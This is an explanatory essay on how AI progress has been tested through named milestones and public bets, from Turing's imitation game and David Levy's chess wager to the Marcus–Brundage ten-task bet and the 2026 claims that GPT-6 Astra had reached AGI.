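# Original comedy, new research and other tasks done without human help as tests of AI progress

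## What a milestone for AI progress is and why people record one in advance

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a task, named in advance, that will count as evidence of progress if a machine completes it. Beating a particular person at chess was one. More recent examples are writing an original stand-up set without human help and repeatedly producing publishable research. People name such tasks partly to settle arguments and partly because the larger question of whether a machine is intelligent has never had an agreed answer.

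### The basic terms

In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet that no computer program would beat him within ten years. The milestone was a program's victory over Levy. Phrased as a question with a date ("Will a program beat David Levy at chess by the end of August 1978?"), it becomes a forecast question, and people can assign probabilities to the answer or bet on it. The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide the answer. For Levy's bet, they would have covered whether he had to lose a match or just one game, how much time each side had to think, and who ruled on disputes.

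A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Levy's claim was falsifiable because one defeat before the deadline would have disproved it. No observation could disprove "Computers will never really understand chess", at least until the speaker explains what a program with real understanding would do differently.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions, used to score AI systems against known answers or with an automatic scorer. It becomes a milestone only when someone states beforehand which score will count and what that score will be evidence of. Otherwise, people can interpret a score of 80 percent however they like.

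### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing refused to answer "Can machines think?" by defining "machine" and "think". He reasoned that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of those words, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

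Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers, so the judge can't go by looks or voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject (Turing's own samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess ending). But the game is weighted against the machine, as Turing more or less conceded. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but in a very unhuman way, and still lose, so failure shows rather little. Turing replied that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine does succeed.

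Turing also made a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The forecast is specific, but it isn't a full set of resolution criteria. A 30 percent error rate is a different standard from "as often as with the man and the woman". He didn't specify the number of interrogators either, and a small panel can give a misleading result. A machine that fools only 15 percent of the people who question it would fool three or more of a panel of ten, and so appear to pass, about 18 percent of the time.

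The paper also contains an early list of things that people had said a machine could never do, including having a sense of humor and doing something really new. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims. He also noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things seldom impressed the critic, who would find the method "rather base". A closely related reaction is now called the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

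### Four predictions for 1967

Turing gave himself fifty years. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, gave themselves ten. Simon delivered their joint address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. In the printed version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions, each with the same ten-year limit:

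- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

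In the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell distinguish well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, where the goal is vague or no procedure exists. In their example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, not numbers. Simon and Newell thought that research had begun to solve ill-structured problems. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of theorems. Another program played checkers fairly well, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the manner of Palestrina. They admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

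Simon and Newell's chess prediction is easy to grade. It was wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline. Anyone could check this, including whether the exception about the rules applied.

The theorem prediction is harder to judge because somebody first has to decide what makes a theorem "important". For the music, Simon and Newell at least named critics as the judges, though they didn't say which critics or how many. Simon also told his audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's output aesthetically interesting, so a generous listener might have called the music prediction half true when he made it.

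The prediction about psychology shows how much a few words can change a claim. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it in full, as above, but the extract in Conversable Economist stops at "qualitative statements", leaving out the last six words. Without them, the prediction could hardly have failed, since plenty of psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians criticized the address heavily. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that had printed it jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke has some logic, because a single machine can refute the claim that no machine will ever do X, but nothing can refute the claim that some machine will do X some day. Adding a date makes the second claim refutable, and Simon and Newell deserve credit for supplying one.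 But in the same address they also predicted that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds, and that prediction has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

### Levy's bet

The ten years ran out in November 1967. In August 1968, John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and another leading AI researcher, lost a friendly game of chess to Levy at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. Levy was then the Scottish champion, a much weaker player than the world champion. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives Levy's reply as a more polite version of "put your money where your mouth is".

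Levy proposed £500, when he was earning £895 a year, as he recalled in a 2005 interview (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of David Levy*, 2006). Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side, and they agreed on a deadline of the end of August 1978. Seymour Papert, who joined later, was so confident in the programs that he wanted to bet on five years. Levy thought this unfair to Papert and signed him up for ten, at £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had worked on a chess program, later bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250, and added a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop.

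Nobody ever wrote the terms down.

The deciding match took place in Toronto against Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, which ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. Levy had worked out that programs of the day calculated very well a few moves ahead but no further. So he checked carefully for short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical chess to see what would happen, and lost badly. He went back to his quiet plan, won the fifth game and took the match 3½ to 1½, with the sixth game unplayed.

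A program did beat David Levy in one game of the match, so McCarthy could reasonably have argued that this satisfied the words "a program that can beat you". The match also ran into September, past the date of the handshake, so a written agreement would have needed a rule for a defeat that came a few days late. McCarthy raised neither point and paid, as did Michie and Papert, though Kozdrowicki never did. The bet worked because most of the people in it were good sports, which isn't something to rely on.

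McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his check. By Levy's account, McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and the real progress had come from brute-force programs that looked at enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. The terms of the bet covered who won at chess but not how, so even a win for McCarthy would not have shown what he wanted it to show.

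Levy won his 1968 bet but still changed his mind about computer chess. In 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In The Spectator in 1978, two months after the match, he wrote that it had been far more difficult than he had thought possible when he made the bet, and that a program might well be world champion within a decade or two, which turned out to take nineteen years. He made another bet, for $1,000 over five years, and won that too. He and the magazine *Omni* then offered a standing prize of $5,000, which the program Deep Thought won in 1989 by beating him 4–0. Someone who knew only the result of the 1968 bet would have learned that the skeptic was right, but Levy learned much more from playing the games.

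### Why record a test beforehand

Recording a test exposes vague claims. Simon and Newell's address contains both a prediction about the chess championship and an announcement that machines now existed "that think, that learn, and that create". Critics could check only the chess prediction. A recorded test can still contain a vague word, such as "important", but opponents can object to the word before any result is in.

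A record also guards against hindsight. McCarthy may well have had an intelligent program in mind in 1968, but no document from that year shows it, and by 1978 he knew how programs had improved. Memory is unreliable even when nobody has a motive to distort it. In 2005 Levy told his interviewer that he did not think he had ever played a match against the Soviet program Kaissa, but he had played one in December 1977 as part of defending this bet.

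Optimists and skeptics can both make predictions without risk, but a bet gives each of them something to lose. Levy staked more than half a year's pay, which is strong evidence that he was sure. Michie's decision to double his share in 1974 was also informative, since he could have left it unchanged. A financial stake doesn't always work, as Kozdrowicki showed, and £250 is unlikely to restrain a company with a product to sell. Public figures probably have more to lose in reputation than in money.

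The last reason to record a test in advance is that it helps outsiders judge companies' announcements. When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from them. That may have been true, but no one had agreed beforehand what would count as a useful or novel idea, so there was no standard to check the remark against. The AI researcher Andrew Ng saw the same problem in claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complained that AGI had become a term of hype and proposed a new version of Turing's test to check such claims.

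### From exams to open-ended tasks

An exam is a cheap way to do this filtering, and nobody has to argue about the marks. But once several systems come close to the top mark, their scores no longer distinguish between them or show further progress. High scores are also hard to interpret. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) mentions two seemingly innocent ways a model could get one: it may have seen the questions during training, or it may have stumbled on the right answer.

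Exam scores would have a deeper limitation even if every score were clean. Whoever writes an exam question has already chosen the problem, decided that it has a solution and prepared a way to check it, so the candidate only has to solve it. Someone doing research or writing a comedy set has to find a worthwhile problem or subject, carry the work through, notice when it has gone wrong and judge when it is finished. In Simon and Newell's terms, exam questions are mostly well-structured, unlike most of the work people care about. A system could be excellent at exam questions and very bad at that work, and its exam results would not reveal the weakness. This is why open-ended tasks done without help are appealing as tests, and several appear in the ten-task bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

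Tasks that call for original work are also harder to judge. The RAND commentary argues that AI-made art is too subjective to convince most people, since a critic can always grant that a picture is technically impressive and deny that it shows real creativity. It finds scientific discovery more promising, because a truly new prediction cannot come straight from the training data and a laboratory can confirm it. But it ends up doubtful here too, because new results that are correct are not very hard to produce unless they must also be interesting and important, and researchers' sense of what is important depends partly on taste and fashion. The same difficulty applies to Simon and Newell's prediction, made 67 years earlier, that a computer would prove an "important" new theorem.

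In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test based on making money rather than on art or science, and he returned to it in January 2026. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that Turing's game reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan. His "modern Turing test" is to give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million. According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the system has to research an e-commerce business opportunity, generate blueprints for a product and find a manufacturer. Success would show what Suleyman calls artificial capable intelligence, the ability to set goals and achieve complex tasks "with minimal human intervention".

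A bank balance is a clear measure, but a system could reach the target by luck. A system that staked the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet at nine to one would have a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million, without any business sense. If twenty systems tried it, about two would be expected to pass. The steps about the product and the manufacturer rule this out, provided that the judges enforce them and look at more than the final sum. Even an honest business can have one lucky year, so repeated success would be much stronger evidence of ability than a single success.

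"Minimal" is the looser part. A person who approves each payment and a person who quietly rejects the three worst product ideas both intervene very little, but only the second supplies judgment that the system was supposed to supply. Somebody also has to watch for hidden human help. When Kaissa played in the first computer chess world championship in Stockholm in 1974, by telephone from Moscow, people worried that a grandmaster might be in the room with it. Levy says in the Computer History Museum interview that he got the computer's British manufacturer to put one of its own employees in the machine room during the games.

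## The Marcus–Brundage bet, term by term

On December 30, 2024, the scientist and author Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published a bet about what AI systems would be able to do three years later. Marcus is a well-known skeptic of generative AI. Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years there, expected fast progress, though he wasn't sure it would be a good thing.

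In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

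Unlike Levy and McCarthy, Marcus and Brundage wrote down their terms. This settled many questions, but they left several of the hardest to a panel of judges.

### The ten tasks

In shortened form, and in the original order, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
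2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions of the same kind, including about things the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
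7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries also carry an autonomy condition: the system must produce them "with little or no human involvement".

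Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. If the tasks are listed in that order, the expert work is writing legal briefs and code, and the proofs are in the top group with the prize-caliber work.

Some of the tasks require consistency. The system must answer questions about novels "reliably", for example, and learn "almost any" new game. The obituary and legal tasks have no such wording. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers fairly complained that the bet is open to cherry-picking, because anyone can get a single fluke, such as one brief without an invented case. A system that invents a case in one brief out of five can still supply four clean ones, so the result will depend on how many briefs the judges read and who picks them.

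Another reader objected to the coding task. An operating system kernel is much harder to write than a newsletter site, and 10,000 lines in a compact programming language can hold far more logic than 10,000 lines in a wordy one. The reader couldn't suggest a better wording, because a precise measure of difficulty would tie the task to one program.

### Two clarifications

Marcus and Brundage clarified two of the tasks, including the one on biographies and obituaries. These must match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, which is a higher standard than "engaging", and judges can compare them with thousands of examples.

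Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task more. Daniel Litt had discussed his concerns about it with Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who originally framed it. An arbitrary proof may rest on a long chain of earlier results that nobody has put into symbolic form, and a system would have to translate those first. The clarified version covers only proofs that quote theorems and definitions in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone can connect to such a library by reading no more than N additional pages. Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced. To succeed, a system must correctly translate the proofs in 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

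They called this a softening, and it does narrow the range of papers, but 20 out of 20 is a severe standard. A system that could handle 95 percent of such papers would get a perfect score only about 36 percent of the time, and a system would need a success rate of nearly 97 percent to have an even chance. This is the only one of the ten tasks with a sample size and a pass mark, so it leaves the least room for judges to disagree.

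### Cost, separate systems and judges

The bet is about whether AI systems "can perform" the tasks, by which Marcus and Brundage meant whether each task would be technically feasible at a modest cost by the deadline. A task shouldn't count as a failure merely because nobody had tried it, perhaps for lack of commercial potential. As a guide to "modest", they suggested about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task.

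The feasibility rule works well for legal briefs. If nobody has run a proper trial by the end of 2027, the judges, who can take months to decide, could commission some briefs from a system of that date and ask lawyers to read them. But they can't commission a Nobel-caliber discovery in the same way, and it's hard to see how they could call one feasible if no system had ever made one. So the rule probably helps Brundage most on the tasks he was already most likely to win.

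Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours. Marcus and Brundage don't explain what people are allowed to do in that time. They may have had in mind engineers building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. But an editor could also go through a novel several times in 400 hours, which would be hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement".

The money raises a similar problem. If one draft of a screenplay costs $100 of computing, the allowance would pay for 10,000 drafts, and somebody would have to find any superb one among them. The system has done the whole job if it picks out its own best draft, but not if a producer reads through the pile, because the producer has then supplied much of the taste.

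Marcus and Brundage also limited specialization. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems, because that wouldn't show general ability. They allowed some tailoring, but not a system built entirely for a single task, reasoning that people don't write great screenplays without having seen a film. They didn't say how many separate systems, short of ten, would be allowed.

A reader suggested that a specialized program such as AlphaFold might satisfy the discovery task. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and its developers had just won a Nobel Prize. Using such a program would probably break this rule, but using two general language models from the same company probably wouldn't.

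The judges decide all of this, and they can consult anyone they like. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the panel. When a reader asked how an AI system should answer if a film is deliberately ambiguous, Marcus replied that he isn't a judge, but that if he were, he would accept "hard to say", with some considerations in each direction, as a great answer.

Giving the judges broad discretion is sensible when the tasks are this vague, and it keeps the bet from being decided on a technicality. It also makes the bet hard to forecast. One judge might think a Pulitzer-caliber novel is one that could plausibly be a finalist, while another might think it has to be good enough to win in an average year. Both readings fit the terms, so the judges could disagree about the same book.

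### Why the three prize-level tasks decide the bet

Brundage needs AI systems to complete eight of the ten tasks. Only seven are left if the sytems fail at the prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries, so he can't win unless they manage at least one of those three.

| Successes among the other seven tasks | Prize-level successes Brundage needs |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | all 3 |
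| 4 or fewer | he loses |

A small failure can therefore decide the bet. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI systems have written an Oscar-caliber screenplay but no comparable book or discovery, and have passed every other task except the proofs, where the best system got 19 out of 20 papers right. If the judges hold to the pass mark, Brundage would lose the whole bet because of one paper.

Several readers thought this made the test too hard for its stated purpose, because very few people could win any of these prizes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* made the same complaint in September 2026, describing several of the tasks as closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

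### What the odds mean

On the terms as written, Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If p is his probability of winning, his expected gain in dollars is

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

which is zero when p = 20,000/22,000 = 10/11, or about 91 percent. Below that figure he should expect to lose money.

Marcus comes out ahead on average if Brundage's chance of winning is below 91 percent, so he could sensibly have accepted the bet even if he thought Brundage would probably win. He and Brundage later added a note saying that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

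A probability of 91 percent is very high for a test with this threshold. If AI systems were certain to manage the other seven tasks, and the three prize-level tasks were equally likely and independent, each of the three would still need a chance of about 55 percent to give Brundage his 91 percent. Assuming independence is generous to Brundage, because whatever stops an AI system from writing a great book may well stop it from writing a great screenplay. If each of the other seven tasks instead has a 95 percent chance of success, and all ten are independent, each prize-level task needs a chance of about 73 percent.

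Outside forecasters were far less confident. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. With a 17 percent chance of winning, Brundage has an expected loss of about $16,000.

Brundage wasn't really risking $20,000, because both men also pledged to donate their sums whoever wins. Charities will receive his $20,000 and Marcus's $2,000 in any case, and the winner only gets to choose which ones.

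How much this matters to Brundage depends on what he thinks of Marcus's charity. Suppose he would have given the $20,000 away anyway, and believes $100 does as much good at Marcus's charity as $90 does at his own. Losing the bet would then cost him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning would gain him $200. The ratio is still ten to one, so the break-even probability stays at 91 percent, but the amounts are a tenth as large. If he thought a dollar did equal good at either charity, he would lose nothing by offering odds of a thousand to one.

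So the odds are weak evidence that Brundage thought he had a 91 percent chance. Levy stood to lose his stake outright, so it was much better evidence of what he believed. Brundage is mainly risking his reputation. He and Marcus seem to have wanted it that way, since they said they were betting to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion, not to make money.

### The earlier offers to Elon Musk

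Marcus had already written versions of all ten tasks, with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, as the intended opponent. In 2022, Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. Marcus and Davis drew up five tasks, and AI would have to manage at least three. The tasks were understanding films, understanding novels, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs.

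*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the $100,000 and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on his website, but Musk didn't reply.

In 2024 Musk went further and guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him $1 million that it wouldn't. In an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus announced that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again didn't answer, and neither did his staff when the Wall Street Journal asked them. No bet had been made by the end of 2025.

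Marcus wrote at the time that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet either. Musk's claim, as Marcus understood it, covered every kind of intellectual work that any human can do, so a single exception would have refuted it. Brundage has more room for error, because he still wins if AI systems fail at two of the ten tasks.

Marcus's post explaining this also included a longer list of things he doubted AI could do by the end of 2025. He and Brundage built their ten tasks from that list and the one from 2022. They dropped everything that required a body, including cooking, babysitting, housecleaning and riding a mountain bike through a forest. Otherwise the bet might have depended on advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

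They also added an important condition, "with little or no human involvement". The 2024 list had no condition about human help for the books, screenplays and discoveries.

The 2022 offer now looks like the easier test for AI, even though it included a cooking task. In the same month that Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning, they gave AI a 96 percent chance of managing more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. This appears to be the old test of three tasks out of five. If so, Musk turned down a bet that forecasters later thought he would almost certainly have won. They also gave AI a 99 percent chance of completing the novels task before 2030 and a 90 percent chance of completing the proofs task. Their doubts about Brundage presumably came from the earlier deadline and the three prize-level tasks.

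### Where the tasks stood in the fall of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so and pointed to the ten tasks he had agreed with Brundage. Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). Marcus is a party to the bet, and no judge has ruled on any of the tasks.

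A few days later the AGI Society, an association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Neither Huang nor Brockman, who had also said he thought AGI was here, had given a definition or a threshold, so the paper put Astra's published results in a table beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage list.

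The AGI Society found no generally accepted test of AGI. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers consider relevant. For example, its table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

The evidence on the ten tasks is just as patchy. In the table below, "demonstrated" means an outside evaluator measured the ability, and "claimed" means OpenAI or one of its customers reported it. "Untested" means neither the AGI Society's summary of Astra's results nor OpenAI's claims for the model include a direct trial.

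| Task | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | None direct | Untested |
| 2. Novels | None direct | Untested |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | None direct | Untested |
| 4. New video games | High scores in unfamiliar puzzle games | Demonstrated in a simpler setting |
| 5. Legal briefs | A customer's praise | Claimed |
| 6. Bug-free code | Company demonstrations and a middling benchmark score | Claimed in part |
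| 7. Pulitzer-caliber books | None direct | Untested |
| 8. Oscar-caliber screenplays | None direct | Untested |
| 9. Nobel-caliber discoveries | A proposed proof by an unreleased model | Claimed |
| 10. Translating proofs | Astra's work on that same proof | Claimed for one proof |

Brundage's best evidence concerns the video games. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, in which a system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every model, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The difference matters a lot for ranking models fairly, but probably less for this bet, because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring.

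Astra also learned efficiently, taking fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that it took 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explained that counting actions shows how much experience of an environment a system needed. The bet limits time, in minutes or hours, rather than actions, but a judge would probably be impressed by either measure.

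The bigger gap is between these puzzles and "almost any new video game". ARC-AGI-3 environments are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Many commercial games have random events, fast action or human opponents, and Astra's score doesn't show how well it would handle them.

The evidence on legal work is praise from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that develops AI for legal services. He said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would and pointed out unsupported assumptions. He may be right, but he was speaking at a product launch, and he didn't report how many briefs Astra had written or how many of the cases they cited were invented.

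The coding evidence is a little firmer. OpenAI showed Astra putting working web applications online directly from written requests. It also reported that Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that a system carries out by typing commands to a computer. Neither result shows that Astra can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, let alone do it reliably.

OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, bears on both the discovery task and the proofs task. OpenAI disclosed it in September, saying that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. Independent experts were still examining the proof when the AGI Society published its comparison.

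If the work holds up, Astra has translated at least one very difficult proof. The bet requires translating 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics. Astra's 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath doesn't show that it could translate the rest, because that benchmark tests problem solving, which is a different skill from translating someone else's proof.

The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The AGI Society cautioned that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. This is a good objection to Huang's claim about Astra but a weaker one to Brundage's side of the bet, which doesn't require a single system.

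A task that hasn't been tested hasn't necessarily been failed, particularly under these terms, because the judges can arrange a trial themselves if nobody runs one on films, novels or obituaries before the deadline. Marcus is unlikely to accept benchmark scores as a substitute. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims about AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Most of the ten tasks are real work of the kind he has in mind, so the judges could test them directly.

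With about fifteen months left, Brundage's most plausible way to reach eight tasks is for the judges to accept a discovery, perhaps a mathematical one, as Nobel-caliber. Unless an AI system also writes a great book or screenplay, he would then need all seven other tasks, including the bug-free code and all 20 proofs.

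## Why optimists and skeptics struggle to agree on a test

Marcus and Brundage agreed on terms, which is harder than it looks. The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took about a month to work out a single bet on AI and the world economy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically, for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as he thinks electricity and the internet did. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan called this kind of summary "vague poetry" and replaced it with literal conditions that run to the end of 2044.

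A good test is hard to word because the tests that are easiest to judge are often the least informative. It is also hard to find a near-term test on which optimists and skeptics would predict different results, since two people can disagree completely about 2050 and still expect much the same things to happen next year.

### Newman's four requirements

Steve Newman, a software engineer, looked for better tests in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, which he wrote in about 2023. He wanted to know how close AI was to having a large effect on the world, and he gave four requirements for a milestone:

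- It is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
- It indicates real effects on the economy and society.
- It measures the ability in question directly, not through an easier substitute.
- It has no degenerate solutions, meaning results that meet the letter of the test without the ability it was supposed to show.

Chess easily meets the first requirement, since every game has a clear result. In the early days of computing, people treated it as a proxy test, an easily scored task that stands in for the ability they care about. Here that ability was reasoning like a human being, which is hard to measure. But chess programs improved through brute-force search, as McCarthy noticed, and such search doesn't require a general ability to reason.

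Newman saw the same problem in the bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practice. A lawyer has to remember things, reason reliably at length and stick to known facts. GPT-4 passed the exam even though, in Newman's view, it couldn't do any of these. An exam question also contains everything the candidate has to know about the case, but a real client may leave out the most important fact.

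So Newman preferred to test AI on real work. He thought it was no coincidence that AI had often beaten expectations at chess and exams, while self-driving cars had repeatedly fallen short.

A stunt can pass a test based on real work. If the milestone were the first published book of fiction by a computer program, Racter would have reached it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, poems and aphorisms. Newman doubted that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it. Racter was a simple special-purpose program with none of the abilities that an author normally needs.

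Asking for a "good" novel rules out Racter, but then somebody has to decide what a good novel is. Newman rejected sales as the measure because an AI-written novel could sell well for fluky reasons, such as curiosity about its author. He wanted a conventional book with conventional merits, including depth. Those merits are much harder to score than sales, so his test rules out the degenerate solution but lacks a clear definition.

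Real work also changes as AI improves. Many open-source software projects keep a public list of "issues", which are bugs and requests that anyone may work on. Newman liked the idea of measuring the percentage of issues an AI system could resolve, because the work is useful and the result falls on a sliding scale. Then he noticed that people would use AI to clear the easy issues, leaving only the ones it couldn't resolve.

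Suppose a project has 1,000 open issues and a new system can fix 600 of them, for a score of 60 percent. Once people have used it to fix those 600, it scores zero on the remaining 400. A better system that can fix 100 of those 400 then scores 25 percent, which looks worse than the first system's 60 percent. Newman called such milestones "self-polluting". Freelance jobs on sites such as Upwork have the same defect, because clients will stop advertising jobs that AI can do.

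Newman's friend David Glazer suggested counting the closed issues that AI resolved without human help. This avoids the problem of the shrinking pool, but the count comes some time afterwards and measures the combined effect of all the AI tools in use, so it can't show how good any one system is.

A test could also freeze a set of issues and use it for years. Newman thought this impractical, because the project's maintainers, who would normally judge a fix, can't be held constant, and solutions might leak into the training data of later models. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, is a frozen set that uses automatic tests in place of the maintainers. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had found some of the issues in leading models' training data, and that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems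 it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions.

Newman thought only two of his own proposals met all four requirements: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is an odd choice because it's an exam with carefully selected problems, and nobody needs the answers. It seems open to the same objection as the bar exam, which would leave only the laundry.

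### Exact wording or a judge

People who write a bet can try to anticipate every fluke, or they can appoint someone to rule on them. A bet agreed on the social network X over two days in August 2026 is an excellent example of the first approach. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. They put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

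The growth has to be measured from the previous peak, so that merely recovering from a slump doesn't count. If income per person fell from 100 to 80 in a depression and recovered to 92 the next year, it would have grown by 15 percent, but people would still be poorer on average than before the depression. Under the rule, income per person would have to reach 115.

The odds also made agreement easier. At four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so someone who thinks it probably won't happen by 2033 could still sensibly join him. Moll's side profits on average if the chance is lower than 20 percent.

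A test based on GDP works because economists already measure it. Novels have no official measure of quality, so Marcus and Brundage left their judges to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber." That guards against stunts, but it may only postpone the argument over the term until 2028, when both sides will know which answer helps them.

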